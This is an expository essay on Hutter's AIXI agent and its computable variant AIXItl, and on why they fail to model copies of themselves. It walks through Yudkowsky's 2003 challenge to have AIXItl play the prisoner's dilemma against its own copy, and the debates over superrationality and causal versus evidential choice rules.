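# AIXI's inability to model itself, and its play in the prisoner's dilemma

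## AIXI, its computable version, and the prisoner's dilemma

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 to specify how an agent with unlimited computing power should act to get as much reward as possible if it starts out knowing nothing about its surroundings. It combines two older theories, using Solomonoff induction to make predictions and sequential decision theory to choose actions based on them. In *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2000) claimed that AIXI behaves optimally in any computable environment, and he listed prisoner problems among his examples, along with auctions, poker and driving a car.

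In 2003 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on the AGI mailing list that AIXI would fail to cooperate with a copy of itself, meaning a second agent that runs exactly the same decision procedure, where a human could. According to this argument, AIXI lacks reflectivity, the ability to represent and reason about one's own decision procedure, including where it runs elsewhere or later. Two defects could cause such a failure. AIXI's hypotheses about the world exclude agents like AIXI, and its rule for choosing actions treats its own action as independent of what a copy does. Fixing one defect may not fix the other, so it matters where each arises in the mathematics.

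### Prediction by weighted programs

Solomonoff induction predicts the next item of a sequence from all the programs that could have produced the sequence so far. A program of ℓ bits gets the weight 2^−ℓ, so every extra bit of length halves the weight. The number has a simple origin. Feed coin flips into a universal computer, one that can run any program, and the chance that the flips spell out one particular program of ℓ bits is 2^−ℓ. The total weight of all programs whose output begins with a string x is therefore the chance that random input makes the machine print x first. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, writes this total as

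$$\xi(x)=\sum_{p:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where U is the universal computer and x* stands for any string that begins with x.

Suppose the data so far are 010101 and, for simplicity, that only two programs fit them. One is 10 bits long and prints 01 over and over. The other is 14 bits long and prints 01 three times, then 1s forever. The shorter program has 16 times the weight of the longer one, so the next symbol is 0 with probability 16/17, about 94%. If the next symbol is 1, the shorter program is permanently eliminated and the longer one has all the weight. When programs are deterministic, as these are, learning consists only of eliminating those that don't fit the data, and the remaining programs keep the same weights relative to each other.

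Solomonoff proved that this works whenever some computable probability distribution generates the data. The expected squared errors of the predictions then have a finite sum, at most proportional to the length of the shortest program for the true distribution, so the errors must shrink towards zero. The proof requires the mixture to include the true distribution. The distributions in the mixture correspond to an agent's hypothesis class, which is the set of possible environments to which it gives a probability above zero.

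### The formula

AIXI interacts with its environment in steps. At step k the agent takes an action a_k, and the environment returns a percept e_k, which consists of an observation and a reward r_k. In the letters that Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, use for actions and percepts, an AIXI agent with a lifetime of m steps chooses

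$$a_k:=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{e_{k+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_k+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q:\,q(a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The innermost sum runs over environment programs q that take the actions a_1 to a_m as input and print the percepts e_1 to e_m. Everything before step k has already happened, so programs that would have returned different percepts for the agent's past actions contribute nothing, and the others contribute their Solomonoff weights. The bracket in front of this sum holds the total reward of one possible future. Outside the bracket, each sum over percepts averages over what the environment might return, and each maximum over actions picks the agent's best action. Hutter notes that these sums and maxima must alternate in chronological order, because the agent chooses a_{k+1} only after it has seen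 e_k.

An example with two steps left shows the effect. Suppose two environment programs fit the history. Program A is 10 bits long and gives a reward of 1 for going left and 0 for going right. Program B is 12 bits long and gives 0 for going left and 3 for going right. A is two bits shorter, so it has four times the weight of B. Either first action reveals which program is the true one, so AIXI can choose the second action to suit it. Going left first scores 4 × (1 + 1) + 1 × (0 + 3) = 11 and going right first scores 4 × (0 + 1) + 1 × (3 + 3) = 10, so AIXI goes left. An agent that had to fix both actions in advance would score at most 8, by going left twice. The other 3 points come from the inner maximum, which lets the second action depend on the first percept.

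The environment is a program that takes the agent's actions as input. Hutter pictures agent and environment as two machines that share one tape for actions and one for percepts, each with a private work tape that the other cannot read. The agent's actions can affect the environment only through the action tape. An environment program q does not have to explain why the agent acted as it did, and its weight does not depend on how well it would have predicted the agent's actions. Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons and does not believe that the game is simulating him. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call such agents "dualistic", in contrast to embedded agents, which are parts of the world they model.

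The maxima at later steps mean that when AIXI evaluates an action, it also assumes it will pick whatever the same calculation ranks highest at every later step. An environment program q returns only percepts, so it can reward or punish the agent but cannot change how the agent will choose.

Hutter proved that AIXI's predictions converge to the truth along the history that actually unfolds, but the proof does not cover courses of action that the agent considers and rejects. Even after updating its weights, AIXI can therefore predict perfectly what follows from its own policy and still be wrong about what would have followed from another.

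### Why AIXI is missing from its own hypotheses

No program computes AIXI. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove this in *On the Computability of AIXI* by letting an environment simulate the agent. Suppose a program did compute AIXI's actions. One could then write an environment that runs this program alongside the agent, gives reward 0 as long as the agent does what the program does, and gives reward 1 at every step from the first deviation on. This environment would be computable, so it would have some weight w above zero in AIXI's mixture. AIXI would never deviate from its own program, so it would receive reward 0 at every step. As it learned to predict the results of its own policy, its expected reward would approach 0 and eventually fall below w. But the history would fit the simulating environment perfectly, and deviating there would earn the full reward from then on. Deviating would therefore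 be worth at least w, so AIXI, which maximises expected reward, would deviate, contradicting the assumption.

How far AIXI is from being computable depends on details of its definition. Hutter had described it as "asymptotically computable", meaning that some algorithm produces a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, although nobody can tell when it has settled. Leike and Hutter show that this is not true of AIXI as usually defined. One obstacle is that finding out whether two actions tie exactly is harder than finding out which of two unequal ones is better. Another is that the usual definition for an infinite lifetime counts only the rewards of futures in which the interaction never ends. An agent that accepts actions within a small margin of the best, and also counts rewards in futures that do end, is asymptotically computable.

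AIXI's hypothesis class contains every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, which makes it somewhat wider than the class of computable environments. It still excludes AIXI, which, as Wyeth and Hutter put it, has "a harder incomputability level" than any environment in the class. The wider class adds no deterministic environments, because any that can be approximated from below are already fully computable. So an environment that contains a second AIXI, and responds to every possible course of play as that AIXI would, is in general outside the class, and AIXI gives it zero weight.

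AIXI loses the guarantee that it will predict well. Leike and Hutter remark that agents of this kind typically function well only if the true environment is in their hypothesis class. AIXI could still predict well, though. If the second AIXI happened to defect in every round of a game, a very short program would predict it without error.

### AIXItl

AIXItl is Hutter's computable substitute for AIXI. He rejected the obvious construction as useless in practice. It would keep AIXI's formula but limit the mixture to environments of at most l bits and t steps of computation. The agent would still have to search every sequence of actions and percepts up to its horizon, and a chess program that uses this kind of brute force plays very badly when it has to move within a reasonable time.

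AIXItl searches among policies instead. Each candidate is a program that reads the history and outputs an action and a number w, an estimate of future reward. Inflated estimates would make comparisons between candidates unreliable, so Hutter admits only programs with a proof, in a fixed formal logic, that w never exceeds the program's expected future reward under AIXI's mixture ξ. A third bound, l_P, limits the length of the proof.

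Before its first action, AIXItl goes through every string of length l_P, keeps those that are valid proofs of this kind, and discards the programs longer than l bits. To choose each action, it then runs every remaining program on the history for at most t steps of computation, sets w to zero for any program that has not finished, and takes the action that comes with the highest w. The program that supplies the action may change from one action to the next.

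Hutter's optimality theorem concerns the estimates. After every possible history, AIXItl's w is at least as high as that of any program within the bounds l and t whose proof fits within l_P. He calls this being "effectively more or equally intelligent". Because each w is backed by a proof, a higher w is a higher guaranteed minimum, but it doesn't necessarily mean more reward. Hutter notes that AIXItl can pass over a program that acts superbly if the program has no short proof or lacks the time to work out a good estimate. He adds that a program that takes over midway may be unable to continue a strategy another began, much as a chess player struggles with a stranger's half-finished game.

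AIXItl needs time of the order of t × 2^l for every action, because about 2^l programs have up to l bits and each may use t steps. Even at l = 20, which is far too short for an interesting program, that is about a million times t. AIXItl must also search through the proofs once, which takes time of the order of l_P² × 2^(l_P). Hutter expects this search to take much longer than the rest because the proofs are typically much longer than the programs.

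AIXItl thus exceeds the time limit t that it sets for its candidates. The limits l and t apply only to the candidates. The mixture ξ, which determines what their estimates may be, still contains environments of any length and running time. Since AIXItl is computable, these include environments that contain a copy of it. AIXItl's mixture therefore gives weight to an environment containing its copy, whereas AIXI gives no weight to an environment containing a copy of AIXI. However, no candidate can simulate AIXItl through to its answer within t steps. Length is hardly the obstacle, because AIXItl's own text is short and grows only with the logarithm of the three bounds.

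### The game and two rules for choosing

In the prisoner's dilemma two players each decide, without seeing the other's decision, whether to cooperate or to defect. The payoffs throughout are these, with the row player's first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Defecting earns a player 2 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. It earns 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 2 instead of 0 if the other player defects. But if both defect, each gets 2, which is less than the 3 each would have got if both had cooperated.

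A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium in this game. If both players cooperate, either can raise their payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting, and if only one cooperates, that player can raise theirs from 0 to 2 by defecting.

The causal choice rule ranks actions by their effects and holds fixed whatever they do not cause. If the other player cooperates with probability p, and one's own choice does not affect p, then cooperating is worth 3p and defecting is worth 3p + 2, so the rule favours defection at every p.

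The evidential choice rule ranks actions by the payoff an agent would expect on learning that it had taken them. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, describe the favoured action as the one that would be the best news. An exact copy makes the same choice as the agent, so cooperating is worth 3 and defecting 2. If the other player makes the same choice only with probability s, whichever choice that is, cooperating is worth 3s and defecting 5 − 3s, so the rule favours cooperation when s is above 5/6.

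AIXI's formula is a causal decision rule. For games with simultaneous moves, Hutter withholds the agent's current action from the environment until the other player's move is fixed, so that move has the same probability whichever action the agent considers. Wyeth and Hutter therefore call AIXI's mixture "explicitly causal". In a single round, once AIXI knows the payoffs, it defects whatever its hypotheses about the opponent, and it would defect even if they included a copy of itself. Repeated play is different because an action in one round can affect the other player's later moves. Over ten rounds against a player who starts by cooperating and then repeats the agent's last move, the agent earns 5 + 9 × 2 = 23 by always defecting and 30 by always cooperating.

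## The 2003 challenge: AIXItl against its own copy

Yudkowsky's challenge came out of an argument about AI safety on the AGI mailing list. Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, was debating Ben Goertzel, who was building an AI system called Novamente. Goertzel doubted that anyone knew enough to work out a theory of AI morality in advance, and he expected to learn whether he needed one by experimenting with working systems. Yudkowsky replied that some basic mistakes cause no visible problems while an AI is weak, so experiments would reveal them too late.

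AIXI served as a test case in the argument because it has a complete definition, so anyone can check a claim about its behaviour against the mathematics. With an unfinished system, a researcher can answer any objection by pointing to a feature still to come. Yudkowsky called this an "acid test of your intuitions", and he told Goertzel that someone who could not find the dangerous parts of AIXI was not ready to build a safe AI. He also claimed that humans can easily solve some physically realisable problems for maximum reward, while AIXI, as far as he could tell, cannot solve them even in principle. Goertzel replied that he didn't see this and didn't believe it, but that he had not thought very hard about AIXI and was typing his emails at 90 words a minute between other jobs.

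Yudkowsky promised a concrete test, which he discussed on the list under the subject line "Breaking AIXI-tl". The test was to be intuitively fair, physically realisable and similar to important real-world situations. A human would pass it using rational reasoning that AIXItl cannot carry out. Only reward would count, so nobody could dismiss the result as a complaint about AIXItl's goals. The contestant had to be AIXItl because no computer can run AIXI. Its rival was a human upload, a human mind running as a program, limited to the same length l and time t that AIXItl sets for its candidate programs.

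These limits make the test relevant to Hutter's optimality theorem. Hutter's website has a page of unsigned extracts from the list, *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*. One message there describes AIXItl as provably as intelligent as any program of bounded length, up to constant factors. An upload within the limits is such a program. If it earned more reward than AIXItl in a fair test, readers who took the theorem to mean that AIXItl always does at least as well would have to explain the result.

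### Why Gödel sentences would not do

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, tried to guess the test. He suggested showing AIXI a series of mathematical statements, some like Gödel's, and rewarding it for correctly saying which were true. He suspected that this was too close to the physicist Roger Penrose's argument that human mathematicians can see truths that no machine can reach.

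Gödel showed how to construct a sentence in a formal system of arithmetic that amounts to "this system does not prove this sentence". If the system is consistent, the sentence is true and the system cannot prove it. A human who trusts the system therefore accepts a truth that it cannot prove, which looks like an advantage over a machine that works by proof.

Yudkowsky rejected the guess. By Gödel's theorem, if the system is consistent, then the sentence is true, and the system can prove this conditional itself. The human adds the belief that the system is consistent, which rests on nobody having found a contradiction so far. AIXItl can make the same induction from experience. Yudkowsky expected AIXItl to judge the first few statements with something like an ordinary proof system, lose reward on a Gödel sentence, and move on to a more complex method that counts such sentences as true. Eventually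 it would learn whatever procedure the examiner used to mark the answers. It would learn this perfectly if a program within the bounds could imitate the examiner, and otherwise it would do at least as well as any human within the bounds.

He even thought that humans would lose such a contest. Someone who has correctly called twenty Gödel sentences true will probably call the next one true as well. If that sentence is a disguised statement that this person will never call it true, calling it true makes it false.

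Yudkowsky was looking for a test that AIXItl would fail, but he conceded that when the reward follows a fixed pattern outside the agent, AIXItl can learn the pattern as well as a bounded human can. His test therefore had to depend on who was answering, as the disguised sentence does, rather than on how hard the questions were.

### A test built from the contestant

In Yudkowsky's test, the upload plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, and AIXItl does the same. With the payoffs used here, two uploads that cooperate get 3 each, and two AIXItls that defect get 2 each.

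Much of the challenge's reputation comes from later, shorter accounts. One commenter on the web forum LessWrong summarized the thread as an argument that AIXI's lack of reflectivity leaves it vulnerable in situations like the prisoner's dilemma. Another, who admitted they didn't fully follow the argument, took the worry to be that AIXI would defect against its mirror image because it "wouldn't recognize the symmetry". Both commenters blamed the limits on what AIXI can represent, but in his own messages Yudkowsky also blamed how AIXI chooses.

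The upload's win does not contradict Hutter's theorem, because the theorem compares programs in the same environment. Here the environment builds the opponent from the contestant's program, so the upload and AIXItl play different opponents, and the upload wins only for that reason. If AIXItl played an upload that was going to cooperate, AIXItl would defect and earn 5, where the upload earned 3. If the upload played an AIXItl that was going to defect, the upload could earn at most 2, which is what AIXItl earned. Against either fixed opponent, AIXItl does at least as well as the upload.

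The test is fair in that every contestant faces its own copy under the same payoffs, and the reward depends only on the two moves. No rule singles out AIXItl, as one would in a game rigged against it. Such a game can be built against any agent, for instance by paying everyone except programs with that agent's code.

The LessWrong commenter who mentioned the symmetry objected that Yudkowsky was grading minds on a few cherry-picked games. For every game that rewards recognising a copy, the commenter argued, there are others where the ability is useless or even harmful. Another commenter replied that the prisoner's dilemma is the standard introduction to problems of cooperation. The reply is evidence that the game is common, but not that copies are. Exact copies are unknown among humans, but programs are easy to copy, so a test for a program can reasonably include them.

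### Golden correlations

Yudkowsky told Goertzel that he had found the flaw when he read Hutter's formalism and "instantly" concluded that AIXI's decision process cannot handle what he called Golden correlations. He had explained this idea to only two other people. He could describe the copy game without explaining the idea, but he said there were many more problems of the same sort that would be far harder to describe.

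He said more about the idea in an exchange on the list with the computer scientist Wei Dai. In the descriptive half of his Golden Law, named after the Golden Rule, an agent's decision is correlated with the decisions of all agents whose decision processes are mathematically similar. In the prescriptive half, an agent should evaluate an action as the output of that shared mathematical pattern, wherever it runs, not only as the output of one particular machine.

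In the copy game, an agent that follows the rule cooperates. Yudkowsky pointed out that it need not be altruistic, since a purely selfish player also prefers 3 to 2. He thought that the moves of players who are merely similar, or who know each other imperfectly, would still be correlated, but more weakly. With these payoffs a weak correlation is not enough, because cooperating has the higher expected payoff only if the two moves match with a probability above 5/6.

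Yudkowsky presented the Golden Law as a generalisation of superrationality, Douglas Hofstadter's term for cooperating because equally rational players will reach the same decision. Dai objected that game theorists do not generally accept superrationality as a principle of decision making. Whether it is rational is a separate dispute. The Golden Law is a rule for choosing, which matters for AIXI because an agent could know that its opponent is an exact copy and still not follow the rule.

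### The three premises

Yudkowsky's argument about what AIXItl can represent has three premises:

1. AIXItl exceeds the limits that it sets for its candidates, so no program it considers is a copy of AIXItl.
2. It has no other way to represent "a copy of myself".
3. It models a world that it interacts with, and not a world that it is part of.

AIXItl exceeds its own limits because it has to run every candidate for up to t steps. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) notes more generally that a Bayesian agent, which weighs hypotheses by probability and updates on evidence, usually has to be more powerful than the environments it considers.

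So no candidate can find out the copy's move by running the copy. AIXItl's mixture still includes worlds that contain its copy. One LessWrong commenter made the stronger claim that a full model of AIXItl does not fit into its own hypothesis space, which is true of AIXI but not of AIXItl.

The limits also don't explain why the human does better. Like AIXItl, an upload with t steps per decision cannot simulate its copy's t steps and still have time to decide. It doesn't need to, because it reasons that the other player is the same as itself and faces the same choice, so the other will make whatever decision it makes. This reasoning works even before the upload knows what it will decide.

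Yudkowsky's argument therefore depends on AIXItl having no other way to represent a copy of itself. Taken literally, this claim is doubtful. AIXItl accepts a candidate program only with a proof about the program's estimate of future reward, and it is possible to prove things about a program without running it, just as one can prove that a sorting program works without trying it on every list. AIXItl's own code is short, so a proof could in principle include it and derive results about a world in which it runs.

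Each such proof bounds the reward that a candidate program would earn if it chose all the agent's future actions. The proof does not identify the program it quotes with the agent making the choice. In a world with a second AIXItl, the proof is therefore about a game between the candidate and AIXItl. These are different programs, and nothing in the game makes their moves match. AIXItl can compare a candidate that cooperates with one that defects, but both face the same opponent. The claim is therefore right in the sense that matters for the game, though the cause is the form of AIXItl's calculation rather than its limits.

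A LessWrong commenter suggested that AIXItl might learn from experience that the other machine is its copy if several AIXItls were put in a room with mirrors and cameras and each could read the others' observations and rewards. Over the years, the shortest program that explained everything an AIXItl saw might be one that computed all the machines, including that AIXItl, in the same way. But an environment program receives the agent's own actions as input, so working out those actions gives the program no advantage. AIXItl might come to predict the others very well without ever applying the explanation to its own choice.

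These questions of representation are separate from the premise that AIXItl models a world it is not part of. *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue in which one speaker represents the views of the author and Yudkowsky, argues that AIXI and AIXItl lack the right kind of self-modelling. According to this speaker, an agent could model its own computations accurately and in detail and still fail to recognise that its hardware can be damaged or upgraded. Similarly, an agent in the copy game might know every line of its opponent's program, and even notice that the program is its own, but still treat its next move as something that enters the world from outside.

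### The single round

Against an opponent who cooperates with probability p whatever AIXI does, cooperating earns 3p and defecting earns 3p + 2, so defecting earns 2 more for every p. If AIXI has several hypotheses about the opponent, each with its own p, defecting still earns 2 more in the weighted average.

The calculation does not use the premises about what AIXItl can represent. Better hypotheses would change p but not defection's lead of 2. Even if AIXI knew that its opponent was an exact copy and knew what the copy would do, p would be 0 or 1 and defecting would still be ahead. AIXI defects in a single round as long as p is assumed to be the same for both of its possible moves. That assumption is part of the choice rule, so giving AIXI hypotheses that include agents equal to itself would not by itself make it cooperate.

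The human's higher score also depends on the upload cooperating. An upload that reasons causally will make the same calculation as AIXItl, defect, and get the same score of 2. The upload wins if it treats its copy's decision as tied to its own, and people disagree about whether it should.

A critic of tests like this one objected on LessWrong that AIXI is a learning agent, so nobody should expect it to do well in a one-shot problem. More learning would not change the outcome of the calculation above, since defection wins at every p that AIXI could learn. But an AIXI with no experience does not know that the other player's move is independent of its own. In Hutter's general formula, an environment program reads the agent's action before it prints the next percept, so AIXI's hypotheses include an opponent who sees AIXI's move and copies it. Hutter's special treatment of simultaneous games rules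 this out by withholding the action until the opponent's move is fixed. Without this treatment, AIXI must consider the copying opponent, which can change the result over many rounds.

### How a false hypothesis can produce cooperation

Suppose two AIXIs play the game repeatedly, using the general formula without Hutter's special treatment. Both run the same deterministic procedure and settle ties in the same way. They start with the same history, so they make the same first move. The payoffs are symmetric, so they also get the same reward, and their histories are still identical when the second round begins. By the same reasoning, either both cooperate or both defect in every later round, so neither AIXI ever observes the other making a different move from its own.

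The hypothesis "the other player copies my current move" therefore fits the data perfectly and will continue to fit. It is false, since neither player copies the other and the moves match because the same procedure produces both. But it correctly predicts a reward of 3 for cooperating and 2 for defecting. An agent with a causal choice rule that believes this hypothesis therefore acts just like an agent with an evidential rule that knows why the moves match.

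The copying hypothesis is also a very short program. It does not contain an AIXI, or any model of how the other player thinks, so AIXI can consider it even though AIXI cannot represent its equal.

Whether AIXI acts on the hypothesis depends on how much weight rival hypotheses have. Suppose both players have defected so far, and the only rival hypothesis is "the other player always defects". Suppose also that AIXI discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.95 per round, so a reward of 1 in every round from now on is worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. AIXI can defect forever, or it can cooperate once and keep cooperating only if the other player cooperates too. The table shows what each plan is worth under each hypothesis.

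| | Other copies my current move | Other always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Defect forever** | 40 | 40 |
| **Try cooperating once** | 60 | 38 |

If the other player copies, the trial gains 20. If the other player always defects, AIXI gets 0 instead of 2 in the trial round and goes back to defecting, so it loses 2. Let w be the probability of the copying hypothesis. The trial pays if

$$20w>2(1-w)$$

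which means that w has to be above 1/11, or about 9%. In terms of program length, the copying program can be up to 3 bits longer than the program that always defects. At 3 bits it has one eighth of the rival's weight, so w is 1/9, which is enough. At 4 bits w falls to 1/17, which is too little.

If AIXI tries cooperating, its copy does the same in that round, and both get 3. This permanently rules out the hypothesis that the other player always defects, and both AIXIs keep cooperating.

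A different rival hypothesis, that the other player always cooperates, could now lead them to defect. It also fits the data after a long run of cooperation, and if it is true, AIXI can get 5 per round by defecting. AIXI can test it by defecting once. If the other player in fact copies, AIXI loses 1, because it gets 2 instead of 3 for one round. If the other player always cooperates, defecting from then on gains 2 per round, or 40 in all. With only these two hypotheses left, AIXI will make the test unless it gives the copying hypothesis a probability above 40/41. But its copy makes the test at the same moment, so both get 2, reject the rival hypothesis and return to cooperation. Each test strengthens the copying hypothesis, even though it is false.

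If w starts below 1/11, however, neither AIXI ever tries to cooperate. Both hypotheses predict mutual defection correctly in every round, so their relative weights never change and the players defect forever. The result therefore depends on the initial weights, which depend on the universal computer used to define program lengths. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* describes a similar split, in which two Bayesian players who consider only a small set of strategies for the repeated game either cooperate forever or, after some finite time, both defect forever. The set leaves out tit for tat, which cooperates first and then repeats the opponent's last move. If tit for tat is added, the best response can be a strategy outside the set.

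Hutter's treatment of simultaneous games would also exclude the copying hypothesis in repeated play. Cooperation would then need other support, such as the hypothesis that the opponent plays tit for tat. If two AIXIs cooperated from the first round, their play would fit this hypothesis, which would give them a reason to continue, since cooperating forever against tit for tat is worth 60 and defecting forever is worth 43. But a joint switch from defection to cooperation would contradict the hypothesis, because a tit-for-tat opponent would defect in the round after AIXI defected, whereas the copy cooperates.

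Yudkowsky conceded part of this at the time. He allowed that in simple problems AIXItl could stumble on a false hypothesis that leads it to cooperate, and that later evidence would not overturn it. He expected AIXItl to fail at more complicated problems of cooperation, but said he had not proved this. The concession is consistent with what he told Legg, that AIXItl learns whatever pattern governs its rewards. It also weakens his challenge, because he had promised a test in which only reward counts. A human who knows that the other player is a copy understands the game more accurately than an AIXI that believes its opponent copies its moves, but in the simple repeated game both can end up with 3 per round.

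The figures above come from AIXI's formula, but AIXItl cooperates only if some candidate within its limits recommends cooperating and has a higher provable estimate than every candidate that recommends defecting. The calculation does not show that a proof of such an estimate exists, or that it is short enough for AIXItl to find.

### Where the copying hypothesis fails

The length of the game matters most, because later rounds have to make up for the reward AIXI risks by trying cooperation. With a discount factor of 0.5 instead of 0.95, trying it is worthwhile only if AIXI gives the copying hypothesis a probability above 1/2. In a single round, the probability must be above 2/3, and AIXI has no earlier rounds from which to learn that the moves match.

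Noise causes a different problem. Suppose both AIXIs choose to cooperate, but an error turns one of the moves into a defection. One player then gets 5 and the other gets 0. Neither reward is possible if the other player always copies, so both AIXIs permanently eliminate the exact copying hypothesis. A looser hypothesis can replace it, such as "the other player copies me nineteen times out of twenty", though its program is longer. A worse problem is that the two AIXIs now have different histories, so the same procedure may choose differently for each of them from then on. If their moves match in fewer than five rounds out of six, defecting becomes the better choice, even for an AIXI that has correctly learned how often the moves match.

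Two copies of AIXI may also have had slightly different experiences before they meet. Suppose that, as a result, one is ready to try cooperating in round 5 and the other only in round 8. In round 5 the first AIXI cooperates alone and gets 0, so it eliminates the copying hypothesis and has one less reason to try again. The second gets 5 for defecting and also learns that the other player does not copy its moves. Both are correct about this, but learning it makes them less likely to cooperate.

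This is awkward for a test that is supposed to be physically realisable. Two machines in a room see it from different places, so their histories match exactly only if the organisers feed both the same data. The uploads also begin to differ as soon as one looks left and the other right. But an upload can judge that the view from its chair has no bearing on whether to cooperate, and conclude that its copy will still decide as it does. Unlike the Golden Law, which requires only that the processes be sufficiently similar, the exact copying hypothesis doesn't allow for such differences.

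Games in which the players have different roles are harder still. Suppose one copy proposes how to divide 10 points and the other accepts or refuses, with a refusal leaving both with nothing. Assuming that the other player will do the same thing doesn't help, since the two players have different options. The proposer needs to know what its copy will accept. A human can estimate this well by asking himself what he would accept in the other role, even if he has never played the game. To do this, an agent must apply its own decision procedure to someone else's situation. AIXI can learn from earlier offers what the other player tends to accept, but it gets nothing each time an offer is refused, and in a new game it has no earlier offers to learn from. Its lack of reflectivity could therefore reduce its reward in repeated play as well, though how much depends on how quickly it can learn the other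 player's habits.

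## Is it rational to cooperate with a copy?

The upload outscores AIXItl in the copy game only if it cooperates, and many game theorists would call cooperating a mistake. If they are right, AIXItl plays the single round correctly and does worse on Yudkowsky's test because it is rational. Otherwise, AIXI's choice rule has a defect that better hypotheses will not fix.

### Superrationality

The argument for cooperating predates the 2003 challenge. Hofstadter (1983), in *The Prisoner’s Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation*, imagined players who are all rational and know this about each other. If reasoning alone determines the right move, they will all choose the same one, just as two schoolchildren working separately will both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13. So either everyone cooperates or everyone defects. Each player prefers the first outcome, so each should cooperate.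 Hofstadter called players superrational if they take into account that the others reason this way too.

Such players gain nothing by randomising. Suppose both cooperate with the same probability p, and each rolls separate dice. With the payoffs used here, each can expect

$$3p^2+5p(1-p)+2(1-p)^2=2+p$$

which is highest when p is 1.

Hofstadter tried the argument on twenty friends. He wrote to each, asking for a single move that would count against all nineteen others, and told them that they were all about equally bright. Mutual cooperation paid $3 each, mutual defection paid $1 each, and if only one of a pair defected, the defector got $5 and the other nothing. Each friend would have earned $57 if all had cooperated and $19 if all had defected. Fourteen defected and earned $43 each, and six cooperated and earned $15 each. One of the defectors, Sidney Nagel, had lost sleep over the decision.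 He wanted to cooperate but could not justify it, because his choice would not affect anyone else's. Some of the cooperators had reasons unrelated to Hofstadter's. One had tossed a coin, and another did not want to go on record as a defector.

### The case for defecting

The case for defecting rests mainly on Nagel's reason. If the copy has already moved and its move lies in a sealed envelope, defecting adds 2 to the player's payoff whatever the envelope contains. A well-meaning friend who had looked inside would advise defecting in either case. The player knows this without looking, so it is hard to see how not having looked could make cooperating rational.

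Cooperating would be good news about the envelope, but an action can be evidence of a good outcome without causing it. For example, people who leave their umbrellas at home have often heard a dry forecast, so an umbrella left at home is evidence of a dry day, even though leaving it there does not prevent rain.

The cryptographer Hal Finney (2006) rejected the symmetry argument in *Superrationality*. He granted that rational players in a symmetric game will make the same move, but mutual defection meets this condition too. The argument for cooperating also assumes that a rational player could make either move. Finney disagreed, because defecting does better in all circumstances and a rational player has therefore already ruled out cooperating.

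Finney put less weight on this rebuttal than on the reception of Hofstadter's idea. Hofstadter had failed to persuade his own friends, and more than twenty years later economists still did not use superrationality to explain anything. They had good reason to resist it, since eliminating moves that do worse in all circumstances is one of the most basic steps in game theory. But this shows only that accepting superrationality would require a basic change to the theory. Finney admitted that he was no expert and that someone might find a flaw in his reasoning.

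### What a copy changes

Hofstadter answered the sealed envelope argument with an arithmetic example. Suppose the envelopes contain other people's answers to 507 divided by 13. You have written 49, notice your mistake and change it to 39. You now expect to find 39 in the other envelopes too, although their contents haven't changed. In the same way, a player who is persuaded to cooperate should expect that the others were persuaded as well. Arguing that defecting is better whatever the others have done ignores this connection between one player's reasoning and everyone else's. Finney recalled that many of Hofstadter's friends followed his argument, concluded that the others would cooperate, and then decided to defect. But if everyone reasons alike, the others will also decide to defect.

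This answers the charge that superrationality requires some kind of telepathy. It does not show that real people reason alike, as exact copies would, and the fourteen defections and six cooperations suggest that they don't.

Finney (2002), in *SSA and game theory*, considered two copies that run the same deterministic program from the same starting state, including the state of their random number generators. They cannot make different moves, so only two of the four outcomes in the payoff table are possible. Finney objected to using Nash equilibria here because they require each player to consider changing a move while the other player's move stays the same, which is physically impossible for these copies. He compared the other player to an image in a mirror and thought it perfectly reasonable to cooperate. His later attack on superrationality is consistent with this, because it concerns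 players who are rational but need not be copies.

Finney was replying to Wei Dai. In *self-sampling assumption is incorrect* (June 2002), Dai proposed that someone who might be any of several copies should choose as if he were all of them. In *SSA and game theory* (July 2002), he described a prisoner's dilemma that made him doubt this. The two players have forgotten which of them they are. If both cooperate, each spends one year in prison, and if both defect, each spends five. If only one defects, he gets three months and the other gets ten years. A player who identifies with both will cooperate, which Dai found counterintuitive. A player who expects the other to cooperate can cut his sentence from a year to three months by defecting, whichever player he turns out to be.

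A defender of defection can accept everything Finney wrote about the mirror. If the copies must make the same move, either cooperation or defection will never happen, so a player comparing the two has to imagine a world that differs from the real one. The dispute is about what to hold fixed in that imagined world. Dai's calculation holds the other player's move fixed and lets the copies make different moves, while Finney's holds fixed the fact that they run the same program and lets the other player's move change.

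### Three readings of one formula

The same disagreement was hidden in the exchange between Dai and Yudkowsky on the AGI list. Yudkowsky had written that he expected superrationality to be much more common among transhumans, the enhanced successors of present-day humans, than among people. When Dai objected that game theorists do not generally accept it, Yudkowsky answered by quoting a rule that Dai himself had formulated. The rule rates a course of action by its average utility over all possible states of the multiverse, and weights each state by "the probability of that state being the actual state if the course was chosen". In symbols, the expected utility of an action a is

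$$EU(a)=\sum_s P(s\text{ if }a)\,U(s)$$

where s is a possible state and U(s) its utility. Yudkowsky took the phrase about probability to be the key. If an agent's decision process outputs cooperation, the actual state is one in which its copy cooperates too, and if it outputs defection, the copy defects. In the copy game the rule therefore gives 3 for cooperating and 2 for defecting.

This shows that Dai's rule can support superrationality, but it would not convince a game theorist, because "if" can be read in more than one way. On a causal reading, the copy's move keeps the probability it had before the agent considered its own move, and defecting is better than cooperating by 2.

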